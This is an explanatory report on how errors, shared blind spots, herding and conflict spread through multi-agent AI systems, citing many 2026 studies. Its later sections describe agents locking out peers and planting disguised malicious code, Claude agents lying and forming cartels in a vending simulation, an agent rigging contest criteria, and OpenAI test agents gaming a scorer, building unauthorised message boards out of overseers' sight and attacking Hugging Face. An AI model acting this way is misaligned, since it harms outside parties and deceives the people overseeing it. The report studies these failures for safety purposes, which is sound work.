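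Where the error started mattered just as much. In two star-shaped frameworks, an error that started with the orchestrator reached every agent. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The fitted model can't explain this difference, because at β = 0.67 a worker would have an 89% chance of convincing the orchestrator within two rounds, and the orchestrator would then convince everyone else. Workers apparently accept claims from the orchestrator much more readily than it accepts claims from them, so a realistic model would need a separate transmission rate for each direction.

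### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also tested software that sits between the agents, splits each message into individual claims, and compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record pass through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. The software treats the rest as uncertain and, depending on the setting, tags them and lets them through, verifies only those from influential agents, or verifies them all.

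The table gives averages over three frameworks with planted errors, many of them worded to look credible.

| Method | Runs with a clean, usable result | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Tag uncertain claims | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Verify those from influential agents | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Verify every uncertain claim | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

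The setting that uses the fewest tokens achieves most of the benefit. Verifying everything adds five percentage points but nearly triples the number of tokens. Two existing safeguards, which judge whole messages or the routes between agents, kept the error out of more than three quarters of the results, but usually by stopping the work. Only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable result without the error.

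Detecting errors barely helped unless the software also blocked them. With blocking switched off, the software still screened every claim, but only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection at all. The good results also depend on having a reliable source to check claims against. The researchers built their own knowledge base for this, and a company whose agents work on new problems may not have one.

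### Predicting the spread from individual agents

An infection model with one transmission rate treats all agents alike. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent's response separately and combine the measurements. Their method, REPA, first runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs.

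Suppose the planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.8, and this agent's output usually changes half as much as its input, so its output changes by 0.4. The second agent also reads the original question, so its input changes by only 0.3. If it also halves the change, its output changes by 0.15. REPA estimates such factors from earlier runs and multiplies them along the workflow. It uses tables of factors instead of single numbers because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another. For example, a made-up fact in the input may lead to an irrelevant answer.

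The tests of REPA covered three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, and compared it with direct regression, which predicts the change in the final answer from the planted error alone, without using the steps between. REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final output would react, and its ranking had a mean correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, against 0.47 for direct regression. REPA did better on all three models.

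REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the reaction, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, hardly better than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. The method can therefore help a developer choose the less vulnerable of two designs, but its scores aren't probabilities of failure. The scores also depend on the judging model. Yu and colleagues compared the model's judgements with those of two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors and weaker agreement on hallucinations. They note that this check doesn't validate the older scoring procedure behind the 0.84.

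Perhaps the study's most important result is that accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when an error appeared in the input that all agents shared. When the same error appeared in only one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, so most teams could tolerate one misinformed agent. This is consistent with the weak spread of workers' errors in the star-shaped frameworks, and it suggests that shared inputs deserve more protection than most individual messages.

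REPA also helped locate faults. The researchers disabled one agent's function and tried to identify which agent had caused the drop in quality. Picking the agent whose output had changed the most was right only 43% of the time, because agents further down the line also change when they receive bad input. REPA, which subtracts this inherited change, was right 77% of the time. In a related test, disabling agents cut accuracy from about 32% to 17%, and restoring the original prompt of the one agent REPA selected brought it back to about 31%.

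### Corrections that also remove the truth

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed errors that models made on their own, rather than planting a particular false claim. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers in its chain, then wrote its own version. They split the answers into single claims, compared these with reference facts and gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

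In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. What happened to individual claims helps explain how both could fall.

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error survived unchanged | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
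| The agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Errors improved far more often than they got worse, but some of the apparent improvement came from the agents saying less. A single agent that could look things up reached 81.5% accuracy, well above the three-agent chain, but it also had a higher hallucination score.

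The averages don't prove that a longer chain is better, because they don't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model. GPT-5.3's average score exactly equals the average for all first agents, and Llama 3 70B's exactly equals the average for all third agents, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama last. If Llama hallucinates less by this measure, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent corrected another.

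A comparison of all six possible orders suggests that both factors matter. Chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.26 and 0.27, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.33 and 0.34. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it went first, so it did benefit from seeing earlier answers. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe experiments with planted errors and chains of up to seven agents, but they report no results for them, so it is unknown whether the improvement would continue in a longer chain.

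### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The scaling study by Kim and colleagues reports amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These factors measure extra work rather than wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call them trace-level factors because they estimated them from the tokens in each run's record, or trace.

They couldn't be ratios of failure rates. If each of n agents fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is

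1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n × p

The chance that at least one of n agents fails is at most n times the failure rate of one agent. If three agents each fail 10% of the time independently, for example, the chance is 27.1%, or 2.7 times as high. The teams behind these figures had at most four agents, which limits the ratio to four. The limit is even lower here because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high.

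The paper's average success rates give the actual ratios:

| Structure | Success rate | Failures compared with a single agent | Trace-level factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator with links between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Only the independent agents failed noticeably more often than a single agent. Most of these ratios are below the range of about 1.1 to 1.3 in the paper's text. A mesh has a trace-level factor of 7.8 but fails slightly less often than a single agent, so the trace-level factor is a poor predictor of the risk of a wrong result.

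The 17.2 figure can't measure spread between agents either, because independent agents exchange no messages. One agent's mistake can't mislead another and can only end up in the combined answer, which nobody checks. Kim and colleagues also found no significant link between the trace-level factor and success after accounting for other differences (p = 0.66). That test is weak, however, because they assigned each structure a single value for all six benchmarks, leaving only five values to compare.

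Their breakdown of errors is more informative about what checking achieves. Teams with an orchestrator left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, and contradicted themselves less often. Adding links between the workers gives them more chances to correct each other, but also more messages to misunderstand. With these links, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, above the rate for single agents, and coordination failed in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for an orchestrator alone.

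### When splitting a task helps

Handoffs can lose information and let errors through. The usual reason given for dividing a task among agents anyway is that an agent with less to read overlooks less. He argues that this is wrong and that the real benefit of splitting is something else.

A research task can produce N separate findings, such as facts from different web pages. A single agent can read all of them, or several agents can each read a share and send summaries to the agent at the top, through further tiers if necessary. The argument is about how many findings reach the final answer.

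In records of 600 research runs, agents that came across four times as many sources used only 2.3 times as many. Crowding therefore does make agents overlook things. But in He's model, splitting the work doesn't avoid this loss. Each agent has less to read, but every finding has to survive a selection at each tier, and the crowding losses along the way multiply to exactly the same total. On top of that, each tier adds a fixed loss from summarising and another from misunderstood briefs. With k tiers,

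findings that survive = N^0.66 × 0.571ᵏ × 0.939ᵏ⁻¹

The 0.571 is the estimated share of findings that survive a summary even without competition, and the 0.939 is the reliability of a brief. The table applies the formula to 100 findings.

| Tiers | Findings in the final answer | Items the top agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a single agent) | 11.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.4 | about 5 |

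The last column shows how adding tiers protects the top agent. That agent's context, meaning all the text it has in front of it, lasts for the whole run, and removing a false statement from it takes a lot of work. A helper's context disappears when its job is done. With two tiers, the top agent takes in 10 items instead of 100, so it has a tenth as many chances to absorb an error. He calculates that two or three tiers best balance protecting the top agent against losing findings. Splitting can also save money on very large tasks, because a single agent's bill grows faster than the number of findings. For the same spending, two tiers deliver more than one only above about 400 findings.

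The estimate of 0.571 probably exaggerates the loss. It comes from cases where a search returned a single result, and a result counted as lost if the agent's next message didn't mention it. Some of those results were presumably irrelevant, so the agents were right to ignore them. The agents were also choosing among search results, which may take a different skill from summarising other agents' reports.

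This protection is also uncertain, because an error disappears with a helper's context only if the helper leaves it out of the summary. If the summary contains a false figure, the top agent receives it without the evidence that might have exposed it. In the manufacturer's case, a purchasing agent that reads only "demand: 105,000 units" has no chart to check the figure against.

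## Why agents built on the same model fail together

Screening messages can't prevent failures with a shared cause, as when the five fraud-detection agents all misread the same phrase. Agents built on the same model are especially prone to such failures because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way.

### Thirty agents that each fail 2% of the time

Suppose 30 agents each make one decision a day, and each gets it wrong 2% of the time. On average, 0.6 agents fail per day. Correlation between the failures doesn't change this average, only how much they cluster on the same days.

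If the failures are independent, the probability that exactly k agents fail on the same day is

C(30, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 30. Adding this up from k = 10 to k = 30 gives about 2 in 10 billion. At the other extreme, one shared cause accounts for every failure, and all 30 agents fail together on 2% of days. The table also includes a mixture, in which a shared cause makes every agent fail on 0.2% of days, and on all other days each agent fails independently about 1.8% of the time.

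| | Independent | One tenth shared | Fully shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Days without any failure | 55% | 58% | 98% |
| Ten or more agents fail together | Once in 13 million years | Once in 500 days | Once in 50 days |

In the mixture, the correlation between any two agents' failures is only about 0.1, yet large joint failures are about nine million times as common as they would be if agents failed independently. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this risk, because each agent fails on 2% of days in all three cases. The fully shared system looks the most reliable on an ordinary day.

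### Identical choices

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives several examples of agents on the same model making the same choice. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

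Being able to talk did not always stop agents from making similar choices. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which computes images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. This is weaker evidence that sharing a model contributed to the failure, because the game gives any selfish player a reason to defect. Anthropic reports no comparison with a group of mixed models, which might also have defected together.

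Agents that reason similarly can also benefit at other people's expense. When three to eight agents sold identical goods and could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without a private channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public board. But agents running on the same model don't always cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with conflicting goals sabotaged each other's work.

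Anthropic did not test people in the same situations, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on the same tasks. It asked 301 people and 16 models to name, for example, a city, a colour or a positive number. Some could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

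| Task | People | Copies of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the task, and their written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer. But two copies that look for one in the same way can choose the same answer. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 failed to differ 11% of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 27B failed 93% of the time. Making the models' output more random helped, but even at extreme settings they did worse than people. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

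### How identical agents jam a queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic reports only the outcome, but an invented example shows how reasonable choices can cause such a jam. Thirty agents share a computer that takes 1 millisecond to answer a request and 100 milliseconds to run a job.

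1. Every agent asks once a second. Answering takes 30 milliseconds of each second, which leaves enough time for 9.7 jobs. Each agent gets a job about every three seconds.
2. One agent gets tired of refusals and starts asking 30 times a second. It now sends 30 of the 59 requests and gets about half of the jobs, while the total barely falls, to 9.4 a second.
3. The other 29 agents find the same trick. The computer spends 900 milliseconds of every second answering 900 requests, and has time for only one job.
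4. Each agent now gets a job every 30 seconds instead of every three. An agent that went back to asking once a second would get almost nothing, so nobody slows down.

This is a congestion failure, in which asking frequently helps one agent but overwhelms the system when every agent does it. A shared model makes congestion more likely because the agents probably discover this strategy at about the same time. Agents on different models would have the same incentive, though, and might cause the same congestion more slowly. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted without the excess requests, so it is unclear how much capacity the agents wasted.

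A better model doesn't necessarily help when agents compete for something scarce. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides without communicating. Agents on the less crowded side won a point, and the others lost one. Some agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Agents on the stronger model | Their average score per round, compared with the weaker model's |
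| --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

If all 11 agents flipped coins, each would lose about 0.25 points per round. When all 11 ran Flash-Lite, each lost 0.26, but when all 11 ran the stronger model, Pro, each lost 0.40, which is worse than chance.

Chong and colleagues derive the share of stronger agents at which the advantage should disappear:

f* = 2ε ÷ (2ε + 2q − 1)

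Each weaker agent chooses the crowd's usual side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. When the stronger agents make up more than a fraction f* of the group, their own side becomes the crowded one. The measured values, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, give a predicted f* of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. In the experiment, the stronger agents' advantage disappeared at about 0.13. But with so little data, the prediction could have been anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, so the match is weak evidence for this explanation.

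Giving each agent a private random number made the Pro agents' choices less alike in two of three set-ups, but it did not restore their advantage. In the records, few choices followed the number. The size of all these effects is uncertain because each set-up was run only one to three times, with only one pair of models.

### When different models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, so buying from several makers may not prevent shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, according to Ross, So and colleagues (2026) in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Part of the difference may come from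 tempting wrong options that would also mislead people. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for the 30 agents above.

*Great Models Think Alike* (2025), which Ross and colleagues also cite, found that this agreement increases with capability. If so, a capable model is likely to overlook some mistakes when it checks another capable model's work.

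Their own experiment gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trades that simply responded to the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, then compared what remained. If these remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (rho) between models, then

variance of the average over N models = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Averaging more models shrinks the independent part of their variance towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. A single model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 was shared. The correlation between models was therefore about 0.48, so averaging such models, no matter how many, would reduce the variance by no more than about as much as averaging two independent ones.

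Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a maker, and conclude that using models from more makers doesn't address the main cause. The evidence for this is thin. Their appendix lists two models from each of four companies, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a maker, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The remainders also aren't necessarily errors. The scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, and capable models may have responded to these similarly because the response made sense.

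### Following the crowd

Agents can also become alike by seeing what others choose, without discussion. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Music Lab, a well-known experiment on how songs become hits. Agents took turns to look at the titles of 48 new songs, choose four, read their lyrics and decide which to recommend. In some groups, each agent could see how many recommendations every song already had. In others, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

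The experiment ran 17 separate groups of agents on each of 13 models. One group per model saw no counts, which showed what the agents preferred on their own. Seeing the counts shifted every model's recommendations away from these preferences. When agents saw the counts alone, the average shift was nine times as large as among people in the original experiment, and it was four times as large when the list was also sorted by popularity. With the sorted list, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models.

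In 15 of 16 groups, people's choices moved back towards their independent preferences in the second half of the experiment. The agents' choices did not do so consistently. The comparison isn't exact, because people heard the music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while agents read the lyrics of exactly four.

More capable models herded less, and with the ordered list GPT-5 was close to the human level. This is compatible with the finding that capable models behave more alike, because agents that ignore the crowd can still reach the same answer by reasoning in the same way. Upgrading the models may therefore reduce herding without reducing the failures that come from shared reasoning.

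Agents built on the same model can become more alike even without contact. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports that agents working alone lost 44% of their diversity of opinion during an experiment, and agents in groups lost more. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that 85% to 96% of agent groups, depending on the model, ended with a unanimous answer, compared with 51% of the matching human groups. A unanimous vote by agents is therefore weaker evidence than a unanimous vote by people, unless the agents are also more often right.

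Group size can matter too. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises work in which pairs of agents on the same model earned a reward for picking the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members disliked when choosing alone, and larger groups settled on one outcome more predictably. The group size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Testing five agents may therefore be of little use for predicting how fifty will behave.

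Influence between agents can also help. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents and found that discussion improved their accuracy on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which have no correct answer, discussion often moved groups to the political right.

### The lying scout and the lone expert

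Anthropic also tested whether agents trust the right sources. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

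In the other experiment, agents did better if they trusted each other. Groups of four had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts showing that the other was better were divided among them. To choose correctly, agents had to recognise that their own information mattered, share it, and take seriously what the others shared. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If a tie counts as a failure, four agents voting at random would have scored 31%.

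Making the agents more suspicious would help with the scout but hurt the groups. Suppose an agent accepts 80% of single-source reports, whether true or false. It believes 80% of the lies and ignores 20% of the truths. If a new instruction lowers its acceptance rate to 20%, it believes only 20% of the lies but ignores 80% of the truths.

To resist lies without ignoring good information, an agent has to distinguish false reports from true ones that only one agent can make. Contradictions can help. The lying scout described things that other scouts could also see, so its reports eventually clashed with theirs. A fact that only one agent knows may have no support from the others, but nothing they know contradicts it. Mythos 5 scored about 85% in both experiments, so greater resistance to lies doesn't have to mean ignoring good information.

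Instructions alone probably won't make agents reject their peers' errors while still accepting their corrections. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested six ways to make models less conformist on three sets of questions. With all six, more resistance to wrong peers came with less openness to right ones. Models conformed most when they had no way to check an answer for themselves, so the paper recommends giving them an independent check instead of telling them to stand firm.

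### Would agents in real use differ more?

Most of these experiments used identical agents in identical situations, which limits how far the results apply. Agents in real use have different instructions, histories, tools and makers, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test agents did. These differences make agents less similar, but they don't remove the similarity entirely.

Using models from different makers does seem to help. When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, the rate at which they gave the same answer without any incentive fell from 58% to 36%, still well above the 14% for people.

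The benefit of mixing models also depends on how many agents a system can lose and still work. Suppose the 30 agents run on three models, ten on each. Each model has its own blind spot, which makes all ten of its agents fail on 2% of days, independently of the other models. Ten or more agents then fail together on 5.9% of days, up from 2% when all 30 share one model. But all 30 fail together on only one day in 125,000, instead of one in 50. Mixing models therefore makes the system less safe if losing ten agents is enough to stop it, and safer otherwise.

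Giving agents different information can also help. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both firms' agents focus on CVs, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one agent focuses on CVs and the other on letters, the share rises to 73%, because the agents no longer make the same errors.

Agents can also become less alike as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The similarity that produced 18 identical branch names at the start of a project may therefore fade later, at least when agents can see each other's work and have a reason to divide it. None of these studies varied the agents' tools alone, so the effect of tools is unknown.

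Agents built on different models can still fail together if they share a source of information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which LLM agents traded one asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Without any commentary, more LLM agents brought the price closer to fair value, and adding ordinary market commentary did little harm. The researchers then gave every agent comments claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only LLM agents, the average gap between price and fair value rose to five to seven times the gap in a market with only random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so an ordinary false rumour might do less damage. The errors were large with both Anthropic's and Google's models, so mixing the two would probably not have prevented them.

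## How conflict and imitation between agents escalate

Agents running on the same model can make the same bad choice without any contact. When they share a computer, a codebase or a message board, they also react to one another, and two kinds of reaction can escalate. In a conflict loop, an agent mistakes another's work for obstruction and responds with force, which gives the other agent a reason to do the same. In an imitation loop, an agent treats its peers' behavior as permission to join in, which makes that behavior look more acceptable to the next agent.

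### Three agents and one program

Anthropic set off conflict loops by telling each of three agents to convert the same Python program into a different language. In each run, the agents used the same model but had their own computers, and the program was on a fourth computer that all three could change. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

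A conflict of this kind might begin as follows:

1. The Rust agent installs its version of the program.
2. The TypeScript agent finds its own version gone. It reinstalls it and adds a script that restores it automatically.
3. The Rust agent's next version disappears within seconds, so it finds the script and shuts it down.
4. The TypeScript agent sees this as an attack and locks the Rust agent out.

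Both agents correctly notice that somebody keeps undoing their work, but they mistake the motive because neither knows that the other has instructions too. All the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They repeatedly shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work.

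Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Outcome | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent stop taking part |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on after four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

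### Why capable agents still used force first

The 98% covers only how the runs ended. Anthropic writes that in runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent often locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, but it doesn't give the share of runs in which this happened.

A more capable model can end a conflict with other agents sooner and still use force first. Suppose an agent's work keeps disappearing because other agents have instructions that conflict with its own. The agent needs 20 minutes to find a way to lock them out and two hours to work out that the instructions conflict. A model that is twice as fast needs 10 minutes and one hour, so it settles the conflict in half the time but also locks the others out sooner. To prevent the lockout, the agent would have to ask why its work keeps disappearing before it tries to stop whoever is responsible.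 Anthropic suspects that this depends on whether a model considers what others are trying to do, which is a different skill from carrying out a task.

A truce can also leave users with less than they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one run, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and dropped their users' instructions, so those users would not have got the conversion they wanted.

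Anthropic reports no runs in which the agents knew about each other from the start, so it is unclear how much of the conflict one sentence in the prompt about the other agents would have prevented.

### Rival vending businesses

Training that prepares agents for hostile opponents may make conflict worse. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing vending machine businesses in a simulation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude models in the simulation lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents. It left out both when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

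This is good evidence that training contributed, although other differences between the models might also have contributed. Anderson gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Ordinary incentives are enough to explain some of the behaviour. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game also fixed prices, because each earned more that way.

### A message board that nobody authorised

The largest documented case of agents drawing one another into harmful conduct occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

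OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the messages back to training. On May 12, an agent left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking whether anyone had found a missing file. Other agents noticed such notes and began to use the service as a message board. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a July security incident did not know how significant the activity was.

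That incident began on July 4, when heavy use by agents brought down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and then restarted the tests. By July 8, agents had a new board. On July 11, they broke into Hugging Face's servers. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked its own agents to the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

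According to OpenAI's later account, its repairs cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, and agents that started work afterwards built a new one with no old messages to read. They apparently hit on the same idea because they were similar agents in a similar position. This looks more like repetition than the persistence described in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which said the agents set up a new board after OpenAI had shut down the first. OpenAI also found that unauthorised messaging became more common during a training run, and it believes the habit grew out of training agents to work in teams.

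Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

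Much of this effort rested on a false belief. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the exercises. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their strings on the first day, and the days of hacking that followed gained them nothing. They couldn't easily discover the mistake, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. The belief spread the way seed errors spread through teams of agents, although these agents were not supposed to be working together.

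### Did the agents copy one another?

There is clear evidence that some agents treated their peers' conduct or messages as permission. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, but continued because, in its words, "task impossible, peers doing it". Another had decided not to harm real infrastructure and paused. When a peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

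It is harder to tell how many of the 700 joined for such reasons. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
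| Seeing what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Most of these agents had their own reason to join, and only a minority mentioned helping others. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. An agent may also take its peers' behavior as permission without writing this down, so imitation may have played a larger role than the table shows.

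The timing is also ambiguous. On July 11, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%, starting when one agent confirmed a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers. A working method makes an attack more attractive even to an agent that doesn't care what its peers think. So the jump shows that the board spread the ability to attack, but it is weaker evidence that the board made agents see the attack as permitted.

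Some of the spread was organised rather than imitative. One agent with an unusually large budget sent hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Agents also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn about the scorer.

The agents on the board were also a biased sample. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of those that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat, usually because their exercise was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. To measure the effect of peers, OpenAI would have to give the same exercises to similar agents with and without a board.

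Even a modest tendency to follow others can have large effects. Sociologists describe this with threshold models, in which each member of a group joins once enough others have. Suppose one of ten agents misbehaves unprompted, the second joins after seeing one agent misbehave, the third after seeing two, and so on. All ten end up misbehaving. If the second agent waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first. Because such a small difference can change the outcome this much, one could not predict much about a group by observing a similar one.

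Agents could also restrain one another. One proposed emailing the real owner of a dataset to ask for access, and invited objections. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. OpenAI quotes other agents that called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But no agent tried to alert a human, and in about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Agents that leave silently also give the others no example of refusal to imitate.

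Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, which were often millions of tokens long. They caught it making errors and expect that others remain. Because it was one of the models in the attack, they also can't rule out that it misled them.

### What Anderson infers

Anderson argues that being in a group made the agents' misconduct worse because bad behaviour spread from one agent to another. He calls this somewhat speculative and notes that the agents may have been easy to influence because they were already cheating. He also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found such spread easy to prevent at present. His explanation is plausible, but the documented facts fit a simpler one almost as well, in which hundreds of similar agents had the same goal and one of them found a way to pursue it.

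Anderson's prediction that such groups will develop more ambitious goals has less support. He reasons that an agent with a large goal needs more help, so it will recruit more agents. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access for the group, but they still had the same modest aim of passing a test. Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

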